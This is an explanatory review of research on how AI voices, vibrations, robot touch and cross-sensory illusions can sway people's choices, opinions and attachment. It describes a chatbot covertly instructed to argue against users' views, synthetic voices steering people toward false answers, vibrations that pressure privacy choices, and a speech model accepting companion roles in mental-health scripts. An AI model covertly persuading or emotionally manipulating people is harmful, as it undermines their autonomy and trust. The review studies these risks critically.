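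Comparisons between separate studies are weak evidence, but they show no sign of a large difference between spoken and typed conversation. Converted to a 100-point scale, the shifts Frantzi and colleagues found for the two assigned stances were 9.6 and 3.8 points, an average of 6.7. Hackenburg and colleagues found a shift of 8.6 points in typed conversations with a slightly earlier version of GPT-4o. They had told their model to persuade people and covered hundreds of issues rather than one, so the gap of about two points may have nothing to do with voice.

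A proper trial with about 600 people in each group would usually detect a difference of 2.3 points, judging by the precision of Frantzi and colleagues' estimates. Each group would be 25 times the size of the audio group in Moore and colleagues' study, but a small fraction of the number who took part in the large text experiments.

### Lasting effects and everyday use

Opinions that shift during a conversation often shift back. In the 2025 text study, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. In the 2026 text study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The effect of OpenAI's spoken conversations had nearly disappeared after a week. This comparison doesn't show that spoken persuasion fades faster, because OpenAI measured party preferences and the text studies measured views on specific policies, which may be less settled.

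These experiments also pay people to discuss a chosen topic, whereas people using an assistant at home may never bring it up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states a chatbot for everyday tasks. For one group, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached, but only when the subject fitted naturally. Someone who asked for help with a household budget, for example, might get a sentence or two about basic income along with the advice.

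After eight weeks, this had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views are spread), with an uncertainty range that reaches down to zero. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income. That conversation moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a ballot on payments of $1,500 a month, the first shift would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point and the second by 21.

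One reason for the small effect is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added a news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who received the intended argument at least once. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation on basic income, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive chat.

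Velez and colleagues had reason to expect a larger effect than a company would get in practice, because they picked an issue on which few people have firm views and paid participants to use the chatbot often. But their instruction was deliberately restrained, and they did not train a model specifically to persuade. Even so, people in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might change more people's opinions, but its attempt would also be easier to detect.

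Participants could type to the chatbot or speak to it in a hands-free voice mode, and the estimates combine both. A voice assistant would probably face the same obstacles. People would still have to raise a relevant subject, and a 54-word aside takes about 20 seconds to say and is harder to skip when heard than when read. Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors could detect covert persuasion by comparing a chatbot's answers to the same questions over time. For a voice assistant, auditors would need recordings as well as transcripts, in case the persuasion was in the tone.

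## What the sound of the voice adds when the words stay the same

In one small experiment, changing how a synthetic voice sounded greatly affected which products and answers people chose. A much larger experiment found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI callers with male and female voices. In a four-week trial of ChatGPT, voice had no detectable effect on loneliness or emotional dependence, though people who used the chatbot more tended to fare worse.

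### Fixing the words or the instructions

A matched-transcript test measures the effect of delivery by keeping the words the same and changing only how they are spoken. For example, a smart speaker could tell 200 people "You can take those two tablets together", using a calm voice for a randomly chosen half and a hesitant voice for the rest. If the people who heard the calm voice trust the answer more, the delivery is the likely reason.

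*What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026) takes the method further by separating the parts of delivery. The researchers made eight versions of each of 24 sentences, one for each combination of two levels of pitch variation, loudness and duration, so they could test whether loudness matters separately from pitch. Each of the 66 listeners heard every sentence once, with three sentences in each version, so nobody could guess the study's purpose by hearing the same sentence twice.

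Controlling the words is important because a language model's wording is usually persuasive already. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined simulated text conversations about everyday questions and found at least one persuasive technique, most commonly an appeal to logic, in 7,654 of 7,657 model replies. If the wording changed along with the voice, researchers could mistake the effect of a better argument for the effect of a better tone.

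A live conversation can't follow a fixed script, since each answer depends on what the person has just said. Researchers can instead give the model the same instructions every time and choose its voice at random. Most differences in wording then average out over many conversations. Some may not, because people might say more to a gentle voice and so get different answers. The measured effect of the voice then includes these differences in wording as well as the effect of its sound.

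### Five styles of a Mandarin voice

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, tested 36 people in China (average age 22.6) on a mock website where a synthetic female voice recommended products and promoted false factual claims. The voice sounded either neutral, like an ordinary assistant, or authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or uncertain. The five non-neutral styles each had a normal and an exaggerated version.

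The largest effects appeared when people chose between options. In the shopping tasks, they chose the promoted option 2.9% of the time with the neutral voice, 35.3% with the authoritative voice and 61.7% with the exaggerated authoritative voice. In question answering, the authoritative voice raised the rate at which people chose the false answer from 22.7% to 77.3%, and exaggerating the voice made little further difference. The emotional voice raised that rate from 27.2% to 81.8%, and the friendly voice from 34.8% to 55.9%.

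Other tasks asked for ratings on a seven-point scale. The effects there were much smaller, and some voices backfired:

| Rating | Emotional voice | Friendly voice | Urgent voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to buy | 3.12 → 3.76 | 2.88 → 3.23 | 3.50 → 3.74 |
| Trust in false information | 4.97 → 5.20 | 4.91 → 4.42 | 4.78 → 3.85 |

The first number in each pair is for the neutral voice. When the researchers exaggerated the urgent voice, intention to buy fell to 3.24, below the neutral level, but the overall difference between neutral, normal and exaggerated voices was not statistically significant. In the trust task, seven people said the tone resembled a sales pitch or a short online video, which may be why friendliness and urgency reduced trust.

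The paper's most striking figure, a 2,027.6% increase, describes a rise from 2.9% to 61.7%. It is so large mainly because the starting point is so low. The three shopping percentages would fit 1, 12 and 21 choices out of 34. On those counts, if three people instead of one had chosen the product with the neutral voice, the increase would have been 600%. The rise in percentage points would have changed much less, from 59 to 53, so points are the better measure here.

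A rise of 59 points is too large to be chance, even with so few people, but the sound may not have caused all of it. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the texts slightly to suit each voice, so the words were not identical. If the website read the competing options in the neutral voice, the authoritative voice may also have drawn attention to the promoted option just by being different. Reading that option in a voice that was unusual but not authoritative would show how much of the effect came from standing out.

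### Whether listeners noticed or minded

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the voices worked without raising suspicion, but participants could usually hear the difference between them. Afterwards, they identified the style of voice correctly 76.1% of the time, and the authoritative voice, the hardest to recognise, 66.7% of the time. Intensity was much harder to judge. In an earlier check of the recordings, 24 other people told normal from exaggerated versions with 55.7% accuracy, when guessing would give about 50%.

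In interviews, 14 to 22 of the 36 participants, depending on the task, said the voice had mattered to their decision. The few who had noticed it change during the tasks thought this was normal for voice shopping or news reading. Participants therefore seem to have often felt the voice's effect without suspecting that anyone had chosen it to steer them.

People may also recognise a deceptive design and not object to it. In *Exploring Deceptive Design Patterns in Voice Interfaces*, Owens, Gunawan and colleagues (2022) described voice assistants to 93 people, including some assistants that the researchers considered deceptive. Most participants did not see the deceptive scenarios as a problem. A company that relies on complaints might therefore never learn that its assistant is steering people.

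Owens and colleagues point out that a voice can manipulate through volume and tone, which a screen lacks. The Centre for Internet and Society's *Deceptive Design in Voice Interfaces* adds that voice assistants often hand tasks over to an app or website because they can't say much aloud, and that a company can do this deliberately to make a process cumbersome. If an assistant starts a subscription by voice but sends people to a website to cancel it, a transcript would show that, but not that the assistant read the price warmly and hurried through the cancellation terms.

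### Male and female voices on the phone

*The Sound of Persuasion*, a study from Brigham Young University, reports an experiment in which 4,300 people talked by phone with AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. Every agent had the same instructions, and the researchers randomly gave it a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. Neither kind of voice was more persuasive overall. However, female voices were less persuasive when they argued for positions that conflict with gender stereotypes, while male voices were not.

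This design lets researchers change an AI agent's voice while keeping its instructions the same. In studies of human speakers, men and women tend to argue differently as well as sound different, so researchers can't easily tell whether a gap in persuasiveness comes from their words or their voices.

The size of the experiment makes the overall result informative. With n people in each of two groups, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about

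2.8 × √(2 ÷ n) standard deviations.

If half of the 4,300 people heard each voice, this comes to 0.085 standard deviations. In Velez and colleagues' study, a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. A gap between male and female voices a quarter that size would therefore probably have shown up.

An average can still hide effects that matter. Suppose a third of the conversations involved positions that went against stereotypes, and the female voice lost 0.15 standard deviations in those. The overall average would fall by only 0.05, which the experiment could easily miss. Testers who try one voice on one topic, or who look only at the average across many topics, could wrongly conclude that the voice makes no difference.

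The phone experiment deserves far more weight than the Mandarin one for estimating how much a voice matters in political persuasion, because it had about 120 times as many participants and they took part in real conversations. But it varied only whether the voice sounded male or female, so it provides no evidence about an authoritative or emotional manner and doesn't conflict with the Mandarin result. The Mandarin study is reasonable evidence that manner can sway a choice, but its numbers are a poor guide to how often that would happen with a real assistant.

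The kind of decision probably matters too. In an online experiment with voters, *Persistence of voice-pitch bias against policy differences* (Cinar and Kıbrıs, 2023) found that when two candidates were otherwise identical, people more often chose the one with the lower voice. The preference was stronger in contests between men. The study also measured how far apart the candidates' policies had to be to cancel out this preference. A voice may decide which of two similar coffee brands someone chooses but do little to change their opinion on taxes.

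Evidence on the speed of speech is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues based their voices on earlier research linking slow, deep speech to credibility and fast, high speech to rushed decisions. Their results only partly fit this pattern, since the urgent voice slightly raised the intention to buy but clearly reduced trust. Some participants complained that fast speech was hard to follow and made them suspicious. But the urgent voice also differed from the neutral one in pitch and loudness, and by one of the paper's measures it was no faster, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of speed.

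### Loneliness and emotional dependence

A voice could also affect how attached people become to an assistant, whether or not it changes their opinions. In a 2004 experiment that Zhang and colleagues review, people found a computer nicer when it praised them aloud, but more intelligent when it praised them only in text. If a pleasant voice makes a chatbot more likeable, people might come to depend on it or spend less time with other people.

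The main test of what a voice adds is a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that compared ChatGPT in text, in a neutral voice and in an engaging voice. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of these versions and one type of conversation: personal, non-personal or about anything. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use of it.

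Neither the way people talked to ChatGPT nor the topic had a statistically significant effect on any of the four outcomes. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, described an apparent benefit of voice for loneliness that shrank with heavy use, but the revised version no longer reports it. The pattern among heavy users was weak evidence because people chose how much to use the chatbot. Heavy users of voice and heavy users of text may have differed from the start, and random assignment to voice or text can't correct for that.

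The trial can't rule out a small effect of voice. The analysis included 981 people, or about 327 for each way of talking. By the formula above, a simple comparison between two groups of that size would usually detect a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, and one that adjusted for people's starting levels could detect smaller differences. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations could still go unnoticed, and it might matter across the many millions of people who use voice assistants.

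Many people also dropped out or did not follow the instructions. According to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, which analyses the same trial, 2,539 people enrolled, and the researchers excluded 644 for missing daily tasks and 101 for using the chatbot too little, among other reasons. They also excluded 29 people for typing when they were supposed to speak, which could happen only in the voice groups. If people who disliked talking to a machine left those groups, those who remained were no longer fully comparable with the text group.

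The trial also did not keep the words the same across conditions. Fang and colleagues found that both ChatGPT and the participants behaved differently across the conditions, so the words may have changed along with the voice. In principle, a helpful effect of the words could have cancelled out a harmful effect of the sound. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) sensibly concludes from the trial that researchers need to measure separately whether a voice has become more human-like and whether this changes people's behaviour or wellbeing.

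A test of a speech model's own behaviour also found little difference between voice and text. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) ran 38 scripted conversations of seven turns each with OpenAI's gpt-realtime. In the last turn, the scripted user asked the model to act as a companion or to stand in for another person in the user's life. The model accepted in 58% of the spoken conversations and 63% of the text ones, a difference of about two scripts. Both rates are worryingly high. The test involved no human listeners, so it can't show whether people find an acceptance more binding when they hear it in a warm voice.

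What people talked about had a clearer effect than how they talked, at least on whom they would turn to next. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports that the share of people in the trial who would talk to an AI about personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9% over the four weeks. The share who would talk to a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.) The change depended on the assigned topic:

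| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The researchers assigned topics at random, so there is good evidence that the topics caused the larger rises in the first two groups. People were also more likely to say they would choose AI afterwards if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings or expressed empathy, after adjusting for topic and for whether they used text or voice. That link is only a correlation, and people who already felt close to the chatbot may have drawn more sympathy from it. What people say they would choose also may not match whom they actually turn to.

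### Separating voice from time spent

Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. The researchers did not assign different amounts of use, so this doesn't show that longer use caused these outcomes. In its summary of the research, OpenAI also describes the link with extended daily use as a correlation.

Chatbot use and loneliness may each increase the other. 404 Media describes a study in *Psychological Science* that surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. People who used chatbots more were somewhat lonelier in later surveys, and lonelier people went on to use chatbots more. Both effects were small and similar in size. If the same happened in the four-week trial, at least some of the poor outcomes among heavy users reflect that lonely people sought company from the chatbot.

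Voice could still do harm indirectly by keeping people talking for longer. The trial tested this to some extent, because participants could continue past the required five minutes a day. If the engaging voice had greatly extended their conversations, and the extra time had made them lonelier, that group should have ended up lonelier than the text group, but the trial detected no such difference. However, four weeks may be too short for a habit to form, and 69.6% of the participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode. The trial also used a 2025 system less fluid than GPT-Live, so the result may not hold for current voices.

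The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely overall. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week experiment with 296 first-semester students that included groups without one. Some students texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some chatted with a supportive AI "friend" and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. This suggests that a typed chatbot doesn't relieve loneliness much or obviously worsen it within two weeks.

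To separate the effect of voice from the effect of time, researchers would have to assign both at random. They could ask some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for thirty, with half of each group speaking and half typing. Comparing the two lengths would show the effect of time. Comparing speakers with typists at each length would show whether voice adds anything, and whether it adds more in long conversations. A third group, free to stop whenever they liked, would show whether voice makes people stay longer.

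## Vibration and touch as a means of steering choices

Unlike speech, a vibration has no transcript for researchers to compare it with. People judge it by its strength, rhythm and timing, and by what they were doing when they felt it. Experiments have found that a vibration can make people look around or reconsider an answer, and that a robot's touch may make them more willing to agree to a request. There is much less evidence that vibration changes people's final choices.

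### How devices vibrate and what people feel

A phone, watch or game controller vibrates by moving a small weight inside its case. Some motors spin an off-centre weight, and others move it back and forth like a loudspeaker cone. Software controls when the weight moves and, on many devices, how hard and how fast. In *Dark Haptics*, Tang and colleagues sent a sound wave to a motor in a phone case, and the person holding the phone felt it as a vibration.

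Designers conventionally use a short, light pulse to confirm a tap, a stronger buzz to indicate an error and a long, insistent one to signal an alarm. One participant in Tang and colleagues' study compared a strong vibration to the buzz of a button that can't be pressed, and another thought of the emergency alerts that governments send to phones.

Without such context, people find vibrations hard to interpret. Xiong and colleagues asked 20 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a vibration matched a written description. In half the pairs the vibration belonged to the description, and in the rest it belonged to a similar description of the same type.

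| Type of description | Right vibration | Wrong vibration | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 3.44 | 2.40 | 1.04 |
| Strong emotions | 3.23 | 2.98 | 0.25 |
| Abstract ideas | 2.76 | 2.12 | 0.64 |
| Calm emotions | 2.68 | 2.33 | 0.35 |

For strong emotions, the wrong vibration scored almost as well as the right one. People seem to feel that a vibration is intense but have to work out from the situation which strong emotion it stands for. The test used only five descriptions of each type, so the measured differences are only rough estimates.

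People can tell simple levels of vibration apart fairly well. *VLH* (2025) describes a system that connects a vision-language AI model to a touch device. In a recognition test, 12 people correctly identified the level of vibration (high, low or none) 81.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When they also had to identify one of three shapes, they got both right 57% of the time.

### An alarming vibration after "No"

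Tang and colleagues tested whether a designer could exploit what people have learned about error signals. They asked 40 people, nearly all students, at three university locations to fill in a phone survey about a new campus networking platform, which the researchers had invented to hide the purpose of the study. The survey asked seven general questions, then three that the researchers classed as invasive of privacy. These asked whether people would recommend the service, receive its monthly newsletter and let it share their email address with other university projects.

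All participants felt light pulses while working through the survey. A randomly chosen half also felt three strong pulses, lasting just over a second in total, whenever they answered "No" to one of the last three questions. They could then change the answer or leave it.

The newsletter question produced most of the reaction. People in the vibration group switched their answer to it 15 times, and three who had first said "No" ended on "Yes". If each of those three switched once, the other 12 switches could have come from six people who changed to "Yes" and then back again. One participant described changing back after realising that the emails were unwelcome. Tang and colleagues don't give a comparable count for the group without the strong vibration.

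People generally took the vibration as a warning, but in interviews afterwards they described different reactions. Some said they would choose "Yes" on a later question to avoid another vibration, while two said it made them want to choose "No" even more. Another answered "No" to feel it again, and one was amused that the phone seemed to get angry.

Participants also disagreed about whether the design was wrong. Some said it took away their free choice, while others called it a small trick. Tang and colleagues noticed that the second view was common among people who felt the design hadn't influenced them. A survey asking users whether they object to such a design might therefore measure mainly whether they think they resisted it.

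Two features of the set-up make the result harder to interpret. A researcher was present while people answered, which may have made them more anxious about mistakes. The vibration was also audible. Tang and colleagues think the noise of the university's common areas probably covered the sound, but it could still have caused some of the effect.

### Whether the group chose differently

Tang and colleagues conclude that the vibration influenced participants to give up privacy. That reasonably describes the three people who changed their answers, but their changes don't establish that the vibration group gave up more privacy than it would have without the vibration.

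The published table makes this hard to judge because it leaves out three people in the vibration group who said "Yes" to all three questions and so never felt the strong vibration. It keeps all 20 people in the other group, including anyone who always said "Yes". Dropping people from only one group because of their answers undoes the random assignment that made the groups comparable.

Putting the three back is simple, since each adds one "Yes" to every row. The figures below are a recalculation on that basis, not numbers that Tang and colleagues published. They show how many of the 20 people in each group said "Yes" at first and at the end:

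| Question | With strong vibration | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend the service | 18 → 18 | 17 → 17 |
| Receive the newsletter | 4 → 7 | 4 → 5 |
| Share email address | 8 → 8 | 5 → 5 |

On the newsletter, both groups started at 4 of 20 people. The vibration group finished at 7 and the other at 5. A Fisher exact test, which suits small counts, gives p ≈ 0.73, so if the vibration had no effect, a gap of two or more people would appear about 73% of the time.

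The conclusion is the same when counting only the people who first said "No" to the newsletter, 16 in each group. Three switched to "Yes" in the vibration group, compared with a net of one in the other group (p ≈ 0.60).

The email question could have revealed a different effect, because by then most of the vibration group knew what would follow a "No". Eight people in that group agreed to share their address, compared with five in the other group. But the eight include the three people who had never felt the strong vibration, and the difference could again easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.50).

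The study therefore shows that people reconsidered their answers, but it does not yet show that the group's choices changed overall. With 20 people in each group, it was also too small to rule out an effect that matters. It could reliably detect only a huge change, such as a rise in acceptance from 25% to about 70%. Reliably detecting a rise from 25% to 35% would take about 330 people in each group. Tang and colleagues rightly point out that even a small effect could add up if a company used such vibrations on many people.

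Tang and colleagues cite a retail study suggesting that touch technology can increase people's intention to buy. They consider ordinary notifications a mild form of the same problem. A buzzing phone can get someone to check it when they would rather have kept writing.

### Drawing attention to the wrong side

Vibration can also affect what people see. In *The Dark Side of Augmented Reality*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied what they call haptic grabbing, the use of vibration to pull someone's attention in a chosen direction. Augmented reality adds digital images to a person's real surroundings. For safety, the researchers simulated it in a virtual-reality headset instead of sending people into real streets.

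Fifteen people tried to get out of a virtual maze as fast as they could and pressed a button whenever they found a notice. As each notice appeared, a controller vibrated in one hand. The vibration was on the same side as the notice for five notices and on the opposite side for five others. People found significantly more notices when the vibration came from the same side (p = 0.005). Thirteen people stopped to look around when a controller vibrated, and the other two had severe motion sickness. One person reported moving unconsciously towards the vibration.

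In a second scene, every notice appeared on the side opposite the vibration. Half came with a pattern that people in a small pilot study had rated as happy, and half with one rated as sad. The pattern made no detectable difference (p = 0.558). With so few participants, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed, but the result fits Xiong and colleagues' finding that vibration conveys emotions poorly.

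Wang and colleagues suggest that a company could use this technique to stop people from looking at a nearby shop. Their experiment only partly supports this, because it included no notices without vibration for comparison. It is therefore unclear whether vibrations on the wrong side made people miss notices or vibrations on the correct side helped them find more.

The experiment also measured attention and movement, and participants only had to confirm that they had seen a notice. Attention can still determine a choice, since a shopper who never sees the free delivery option can't pick it. A misleading cue would probably do more harm to someone using AIDEN, an assistant that guides blind people to objects by vibration, because that person can't check the cue by looking.

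### The Midas touch

In 1984 Crusco and Wetzel reported that waitresses received larger tips when they briefly touched customers on the hand or shoulder while returning their change. They called this the Midas touch. *The persuasive power of robot touch* (Hoffmann and Krämer, 2021) lists other studies in which a touch made people more willing to sign a petition, lend a dime or look after a stranger's dog.

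In *Increasing compliance with a request* (2008), a woman asked 360 bystanders to fill in a questionnaire and touched each one once, twice or not at all. More people agreed when she touched them, and two touches worked better than one.

The finding may not hold for people who dislike being touched. In a study described by the Wisconsin School of Business, guides touched visitors on the arm during a campus tour, and visitors who were uncomfortable with touch rated both the guide and the campus lower. A related claim, that holding a heavy clipboard makes a job candidate seem better, failed a careful replication. *Incidental Haptic Sensations May Not Influence Social Judgments* reports evidence that the clipboard's weight made no difference to people's overall evaluation of the candidate. That experiment tested the feel of an object, so it doesn't count directly against the effect of a friendly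 touch.

A more recent experiment, reported by Bregulla, Packheiser and colleagues in *Affective touch and face recognition*, did use a human hand. A hidden assistant stroked or held the forearms of 57 people while they imagined that the touch came from a face on a screen. The evidence on whether this made the faces seem more trustworthy was inconclusive. Nobody asked the participants for a favour, so the study did not test whether touch makes people comply.

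Another problem is that the person doing the touching usually knows what the experiment is about. A waitress who touches a customer may also smile more or speak more warmly, and the customer may be tipping more because of that. A device can help separate the effect of touch from the effect of such behavior, because it can touch a participant without the person asking them for help knowing whether it did.

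In the experiment reported in *The virtual midas touch*, people were more often willing to help after a strap stimulated their upper arm, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The effect was about as large as that of real touch in earlier research, so the experiment may have been too small to detect it reliably. *A virtual Midas touch?* (2014) followed with two more experiments, one of which kept the person asking for help unaware of who had received a touch. Together with a meta-analysis (a pooling of results from several studies), these experiments suggested that the strap increased helping about as much as real touch does.

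This is the best evidence that stimulation from a machine can make people more compliant. But the strap stood in for another person's touch during an interaction with that person. A phone buzz that doesn't represent anyone's touch may not have the same effect, and the buzz in *Dark Haptics* felt like a reprimand to most people.

### Touch from a robot

A robot's touch doesn't have to represent another person's. Hoffmann and Krämer had 48 students talk to NAO, a plastic humanoid robot about 57 centimetres tall that acted as a student counsellor. The robot patted half of them on the back of the hand at four points in the conversation. For the rest, it made almost the same movement without touching the hand. During the third pat, it asked whether the student was interested in a course in business English.

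Of the students who gave a clear answer, 17 of 21 (81%) said yes when the robot touched them and 10 of 21 (48%) when it didn't. The paper gives 63% and 37%, but those are each group's share of all the yes answers. The difference between the groups is large but far from certain. Hoffmann and Krämer report p = 0.02, but the Fisher exact test gives about 0.05, or about 0.08 if the six students who gave answers such as "maybe" count as not having agreed.

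The researchers also excluded one woman in the touch group who strongly disliked touch, because her answers differed sharply from everyone else's. But she may be the sort of person on whom a robot's touch would backfire.

Saying yes required little of the students, because they were only expressing interest. In a second test, the experimenter dropped some papers after the conversation, and 13 of 23 students in the touch group helped pick them up, compared with 9 of 23 in the other group. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Touch didn't improve the students' opinion of the robot, but it did make them laugh more and feel better during the conversation, so it may have worked by putting them in a good mood.

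Results from other studies of robot touch are also mixed. Hoffmann and Krämer describe one study in which people kept at a dull task longer when a robot stroked their hand, and another in which a robot's touch during a scary film didn't make people more willing to donate money. A review, *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction*, describes a study in which touch from the humanoid robot Pepper didn't affect how likeable or intelligent people found it. Children may respond more strongly. *Socially assistive robots in child healthcare* found that trust was highest among children whose session included hugging the robot. Higher trust could make a child more willing to follow a robot's suggestions, but this finding is only about trust.

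### Vibrations generated by AI

No published study appears to have let an AI system choose vibrations to steer someone's decisions. People designed the vibrations in Tang's and Wang's experiments. People also scripted NAO's pats, and a person in another room operated the robot. In the recognition tests for *VLH* and a similar system, *HapticVLM* (2025), participants felt patterns in random order, so those tests don't show what a model would choose.

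AI models that generate vibrations from a description are improving. Xiong and colleagues compared their model with an earlier one, HapticGen, using 25 short descriptions. Thirty people felt five vibrations from each model for every description, without knowing which model made them. They judged more than 70% of the new model's vibrations suitable, compared with 40.5% of HapticGen's.

The new model still doesn't follow precise instructions, such as a request for the intensity to fall rapidly. It is also too slow for most real-time use, so an assistant couldn't easily generate a new vibration in the middle of a conversation. Xiong and colleagues trained it partly on people's preferences between vibrations, but a vibration that people like doesn't necessarily change what they do.

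An assistant wouldn't need to generate new vibration patterns to influence someone in this way, because phones come with ready-made ones. In *Dark Haptics*, people probably took the strong pulses to mean "mistake" largely because the pulses came straight after "No". The more relevant ability for an AI system may therefore be choosing when to trigger a vibration, which the studies of generated vibration don't test.

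### How far away others can notice

If an assistant pressures someone aloud, other people in the room can hear it and object, but they may not notice a vibration. Heya and Arefin (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Covert Communication Using Encrypted Wearable Gesture Recognition*, measured how far away people could perceive vibrations from a smartwatch. At a strength that wearers felt reliably, others noticed a watch on the wrist only within about half a metre. They noticed stronger vibrations from farther away, as well as vibrations from a watch lying on a surface.

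Heya and Arefin don't report how many observers took part or how noisy the room was, so half a metre is only a rough guide. By that measure, the brother of the woman with the tablets might notice her watch buzz if he sat beside her on the sofa, but probably not from a chair across the room.

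## Illusions across the senses, stimuli below awareness and the EU ban on subliminal techniques

Sound and touch can also influence people by changing what they perceive through another sense. These illusions are well established in the laboratory, though some people rarely experience them. The evidence that hidden messages influence people is much weaker. People can process a word without noticing it, but the effects are small and usually brief, and the self-help tapes that made hidden messages popular failed a careful test. EU law nevertheless bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques if the techniques distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. Faint audio would usually not meet those two conditions.

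### When one sense changes another

A crossmodal effect is a change in what a person perceives through one sense, caused by a stimulus to another. The best-known example comes from *Hearing Lips and Seeing Voices* (1976), in which McGurk and MacDonald filmed a woman repeating syllables and dubbed the sound of one syllable onto the lip movements for another. When the sound was "ba" and the lips formed "ga", 98% of adults' answers were "da". The adults identified "ba" correctly when they listened without watching.

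This McGurk effect is less universal than that figure suggests. Mallick, Magnotti and Beauchamp (2015), in *Variability and Stability in the McGurk Effect*, tested 165 adults with 12 such recordings. Some people never experienced the illusion and others experienced it every time. The weakest recording produced it 17% of the time and the strongest 58%. For any one recording, about three-quarters of people experienced the illusion either almost always or almost never, so a product tester who was immune to it would notice nothing wrong. Results barely changed for the 40 people who took the test again a year later.

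Sound can also change what people see. In *What You See Is What You Hear* (2000), Shams, Kamitani and Shimojo asked eight people to count the flashes of a white disc while a varying number of beeps played. When a single flash came with two or more beeps, people consistently reported more than one flash. The illusion faded when the beeps and the flash were more than about a tenth of a second apart. Later researchers have mostly measured how often each person sees the extra flash, not how many people ever see it, and this rate varies widely. In a large 2019 study of older adults in Ireland, Hernández, Setti and colleagues found that the rate differed with age, sex and cognitive health.

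The most famous touch illusion depends on sight. In *Rubber Hands 'Feel' Touch That Eyes See*, Botvinick and Cohen (1998) hid the left arm of each of ten people behind a screen and put a rubber hand in view. They then used paintbrushes to stroke both hands in synchrony for ten minutes. People reported feeling the touch where they saw the rubber hand, and often felt that the rubber hand was their own. Later studies commonly find that a fifth to a third of people do not experience the illusion.

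Expectation may explain part of the rubber hand illusion. Lush and colleagues (2020) tested 353 people and found that those who responded more strongly to hypnotic suggestion also reported a stronger illusion. Some participants may therefore be producing the feeling they think they are expected to have, even if they don't mean to.

An AI system that speaks through an animated face could accidentally cause the McGurk effect. If the lips don't match the speech, some people might hear a different consonant from the one in the audio. Testing the sound and the picture separately could miss this, because neither would contain an error on its own. The risk is probably greatest for unfamiliar names and codes, since the rest of a sentence usually makes an ordinary word clear.

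### Changing what people perceive and changing what they do

An illusion changes a percept, meaning what someone sees, hears or feels, but the person's decision may not follow from that percept. Rosenthal, Shimojo and Shams (2009), in *Sound-Induced Flash Illusion Is Resistant to Feedback Training*, told people after each trial whether they had counted the flashes correctly. Feedback alone did not reduce the illusion. Participants who were also paid for accuracy learned to answer "one", but reported that they still saw two flashes.

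Changing what people perceive can also change what they do without their deciding to. A virtual-reality headset can turn the scene slightly as someone walks, and the walker curves to compensate while believing the path is straight. Steinicke and colleagues (2010) estimated that people fail to notice this when the real path follows a circle with a radius of at least 22 metres. Designers use the technique to fit a large virtual world into a small room. Tseng and colleagues (2022), in *The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality*, built two applications to show that someone could misuse such techniques to cause physical harm.

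*Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks in Mixed Reality*, by Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023), is the main user study of deliberate deception in mixed reality, which blends digital content with a person's real surroundings. They gave 21 people simple tasks in a headset and interfered with what they saw, what they heard or their awareness of their surroundings. The interference made people perform worse and also affected their performance in later rounds without interference, apparently because they had become wary. Some invented ways to protect themselves, which sometimes backfired.

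That carry-over may matter more than the original errors, because a driver who has learned to distrust false warning sounds might also ignore a real one. But the study tested very few people on short tasks, so it can't show how often this would happen on the road.

Later work has focused more on the technology than on its users. Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that all five augmented-reality platforms they tested allowed at least three of their five test attacks, in which one part of an app interfered with content from another. These attacks relied on visual content and simulated input. Together with Wang and colleagues' maze experiment, in which vibration drew people's attention to one side, this research supports concern about misdirection and accidents, but it provides little evidence on whether a crossmodal illusion can change what someone buys or believes.

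### Smell and heat

Evidence on smell and heat is limited. In *Subliminal Smells Can Guide Social Preferences* (2007), Li, Moallem and colleagues had people rate faces after sniffing odours too weak to detect reliably. Pleasant and unpleasant odours shifted the ratings, but only among people who could not tell that an odour was present. The study had a few dozen participants, and rating a stranger's face has few consequences.

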